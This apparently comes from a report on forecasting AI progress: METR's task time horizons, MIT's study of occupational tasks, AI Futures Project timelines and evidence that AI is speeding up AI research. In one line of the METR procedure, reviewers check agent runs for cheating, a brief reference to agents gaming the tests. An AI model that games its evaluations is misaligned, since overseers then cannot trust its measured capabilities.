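Cotra's model measures what goes into AI. METR, where she now works, measures what comes out. It has a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times.
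2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals H, the fraction is 1/2 whatever k is.

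A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every 16-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

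The human times come from people new to the project, as a contractor might be, so an employee who knows the code would be faster. METR also requires a task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

### From two working days to a working year

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose the frontier stood at 16 hours, or two working days, in March 2026, when METR evaluated that model. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a target is

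months = D × log₂(target / 16 hours)

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which makes similar projections, counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. Reaching those horizons would take about 3.4 and 7.0 more doublings. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
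|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in March 2026 | 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 16 hours in March 2026 | 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The last row uses METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figures are second-hand and the tasks have changed, but a rise from 16 hours to 40 in about six months implies a doubling time of four to five months, so the fast trend has continued so far.

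### Why the extrapolation is fragile

Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that METR's earlier suite had only 19 software tasks that took people more than 8 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year.

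The 50% standard is also too low for most jobs. On the curve above with k = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If so, the 99% horizon would reach any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon. But METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon, and measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

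Success at software may not carry over to other work. METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when a person judges the whole result instead of relying on automated tests. Its November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

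Researchers also disagree about the shape of the trend. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, and the line matches 15 leading models very closely (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that these data establish exponential growth. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a close fit can't show whether growth will later level off. METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that without one a fitted S-curve could level off almost anywhere. Both points are fair. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data with other statistical models and examines what the horizons are useful for. Despite its criticisms, it accepts that capabilities are, in a certain sense, advancing very quickly.

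Progress could also be faster than the extrapolation predicts. Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Nobody would split one bug fix among five people, but a year-long project nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could also divide up a project and keep good records, they might finish projects of almost any length. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check, with only moderately sophisticated software to direct them.

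Cotra's own forecast erred in that direction. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. She gave up that forecast within two months, and by September Astra had reached roughly 40 hours.

### Six thousand ordinary tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested language models on work well beyond software. They turned 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do into about 12,000 concrete assignments and gave each one to 5 of 41 models. People with experience of the job scored the results from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager could use the work without edits.

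The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the assignments, with averages from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the assignments covered paperwork such as instructions and reports, not the repairs. Frontier models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if this trend continues, success will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing and improvements in algorithms may slow.

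In the MIT results, making a task ten times as long lowered success surprisingly little, from 60% to about 53%. On the METR-style curve with k = 1, the same change would lower success from 50% to 9%. METR's results therefore suggest that AI fails at long tasks until it suddenly becomes able to do them, while the MIT results suggest that it improves gradually at short and long tasks together.

Doubling times are a misleading measure of automation when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimate. But each doubling raises the success rate on tasks of a given length by only about 2 percentage points, so four or five doublings a year raise it by only 8 to 10 points.

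The MIT study is better evidence than METR's about office work in general, but its standard is easier to meet because someone reading a finished report may not notice a mistake that would cost the company money a month later. Mertens and colleagues also began by having GPT-4 select the tasks in which AI could reduce the time needed by at least 10%. Their 2030 estimate therefore doesn't cover the tasks GPT-4 left out, including purely physical ones. Even a 97% success rate also falls short of success at every task.

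### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this later milestone "AGI", a much more demanding definition than Alexander's.

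In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and had lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

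Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree partly about inputs and partly about intuitions, which are harder to examine. According to the AI Futures Project, their biggest remaining difference is probably at a "pure vibes-level". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to the milestone in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland does not.

Their model relied on time horizons, so it was very sensitive to whether successive doublings of the horizon get quicker. If the first doubling takes four months and seven are needed, they take 28 months at a steady pace. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven take 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, the seven take 38 months. The existing data can't establish which of these patterns is right.

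In its next update, the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The other, which the group prefers, uses "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

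5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from summer 2026, this gives spring 2028. The least certain input is the present uplift. Anthropic employees' survey answers averaged 4, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but considered those figures too low. Using 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the minimum, moves the date to early 2030. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in the fuller model, adds less than four months.

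All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The group's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. He lowered his result from the model, a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, to 60%.

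The group moved its dates slightly earlier in this update. It also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so regulation or pauses would push the dates later.

Kokotajlo's other check is "AI 2027", a scenario he and others published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, companies automating their own research and reaching superhuman AI around the end of 2027. The group regularly compares the scenario with events, and in mid-2026 it estimated that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The scenario was right about the spread of coding agents in early 2026, but it wrongly predicted that by now China would have merged its AI projects and the leading American company would be secure against cybercrime gangs.

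The scenario deserves some credit for being roughly right for a year and a half. But its early chapters mostly extended existing trends, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up AI research, which has hardly been tested so far.

### AI that does AI research

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, each model could help build a better one sooner. This is the main reason to think that AGI might arrive earlier than the trends suggest. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom described a similar path, from help with programming to systems that run whole research projects. They disagreed about how fast progress would be after that.

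The companies report that they are well on the way to automating their own AI research and development. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research collect the companies' figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies will soon hand over the whole process to AI, and cite the companies' own expectation that this will happen in 2027 or 2028.

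These figures measure activity, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Amdahl's law explains why. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes coding 12 times faster, the whole project goes only 2.2 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. Amdahl's law also means that removing the last slow human steps brings the largest gains. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's sessions goes to waiting for a person.

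METR tried to measure the overall effect during the visit to Anthropic that Christiano described, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. METR found no obstacle likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding.

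This is the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it surprised METR's own team, which makes it less likely that the researchers found only what they expected. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the analysis. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

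In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than those it can handle on METR's benchmark. The length of task that AI could do at 80% reliability inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either "AI 2027" or METR's trend implied. That comparison covers only four months, and he used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. His findings and METR's can both be true, because models can improve quickly on well-defined tasks while still struggling with the messy ones that make up much of a researcher's work.

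One of those messy tasks is choosing which ideas to pursue. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave this task out. Evidence on research judgement is limited and mixed. METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed, but the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research judgement on tasks with checkable answers.

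Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, so a company with thousands of agents could still run only as many experiments as its computing power allowed. Chan and colleagues expect at least some speed-up despite such limits. In March 2026, Cotra estimated about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and considered full automation much more likely within three to five years.

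### Which assumption matters most

If the time horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a 2,000-hour working year in mid-2028. The calculation is simple enough that readers can change one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The starting horizon was really 32 hours | 4 months earlier |
| Progress becomes twice as fast from spring 2027 | 7 months earlier |
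| A working month is enough | 14 months earlier |
| The doubling time is seven months | 21 months later |
| The horizon for the work in question is 1,000 times shorter | 40 months later |

Research automation has a modest effect here because the target is already close. Doubling the speed of progress halves the remaining time, which saves six months if the target is a year away and ten years if it is twenty years away. A forecaster could also count this effect twice, because the recent doubling time of about four months may already include some of the help AI gives researchers.

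The last row makes the largest difference, and it isn't an extreme case, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A horizon 1,000 times shorter than 16 hours is about one minute. If that horizon also doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year in early 2036, about seven and a half years after the horizon for software did.

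That calculation still assumes a steady trend for the slower skill, and METR's chart includes no trend for nursing or plumbing. The AI Futures Project's most advanced milestone before superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks, and the MIT study excludes purely physical ones. To predict when machines will match people at *every* task, a forecaster would also have to guess how quickly automated researchers could solve robotics.
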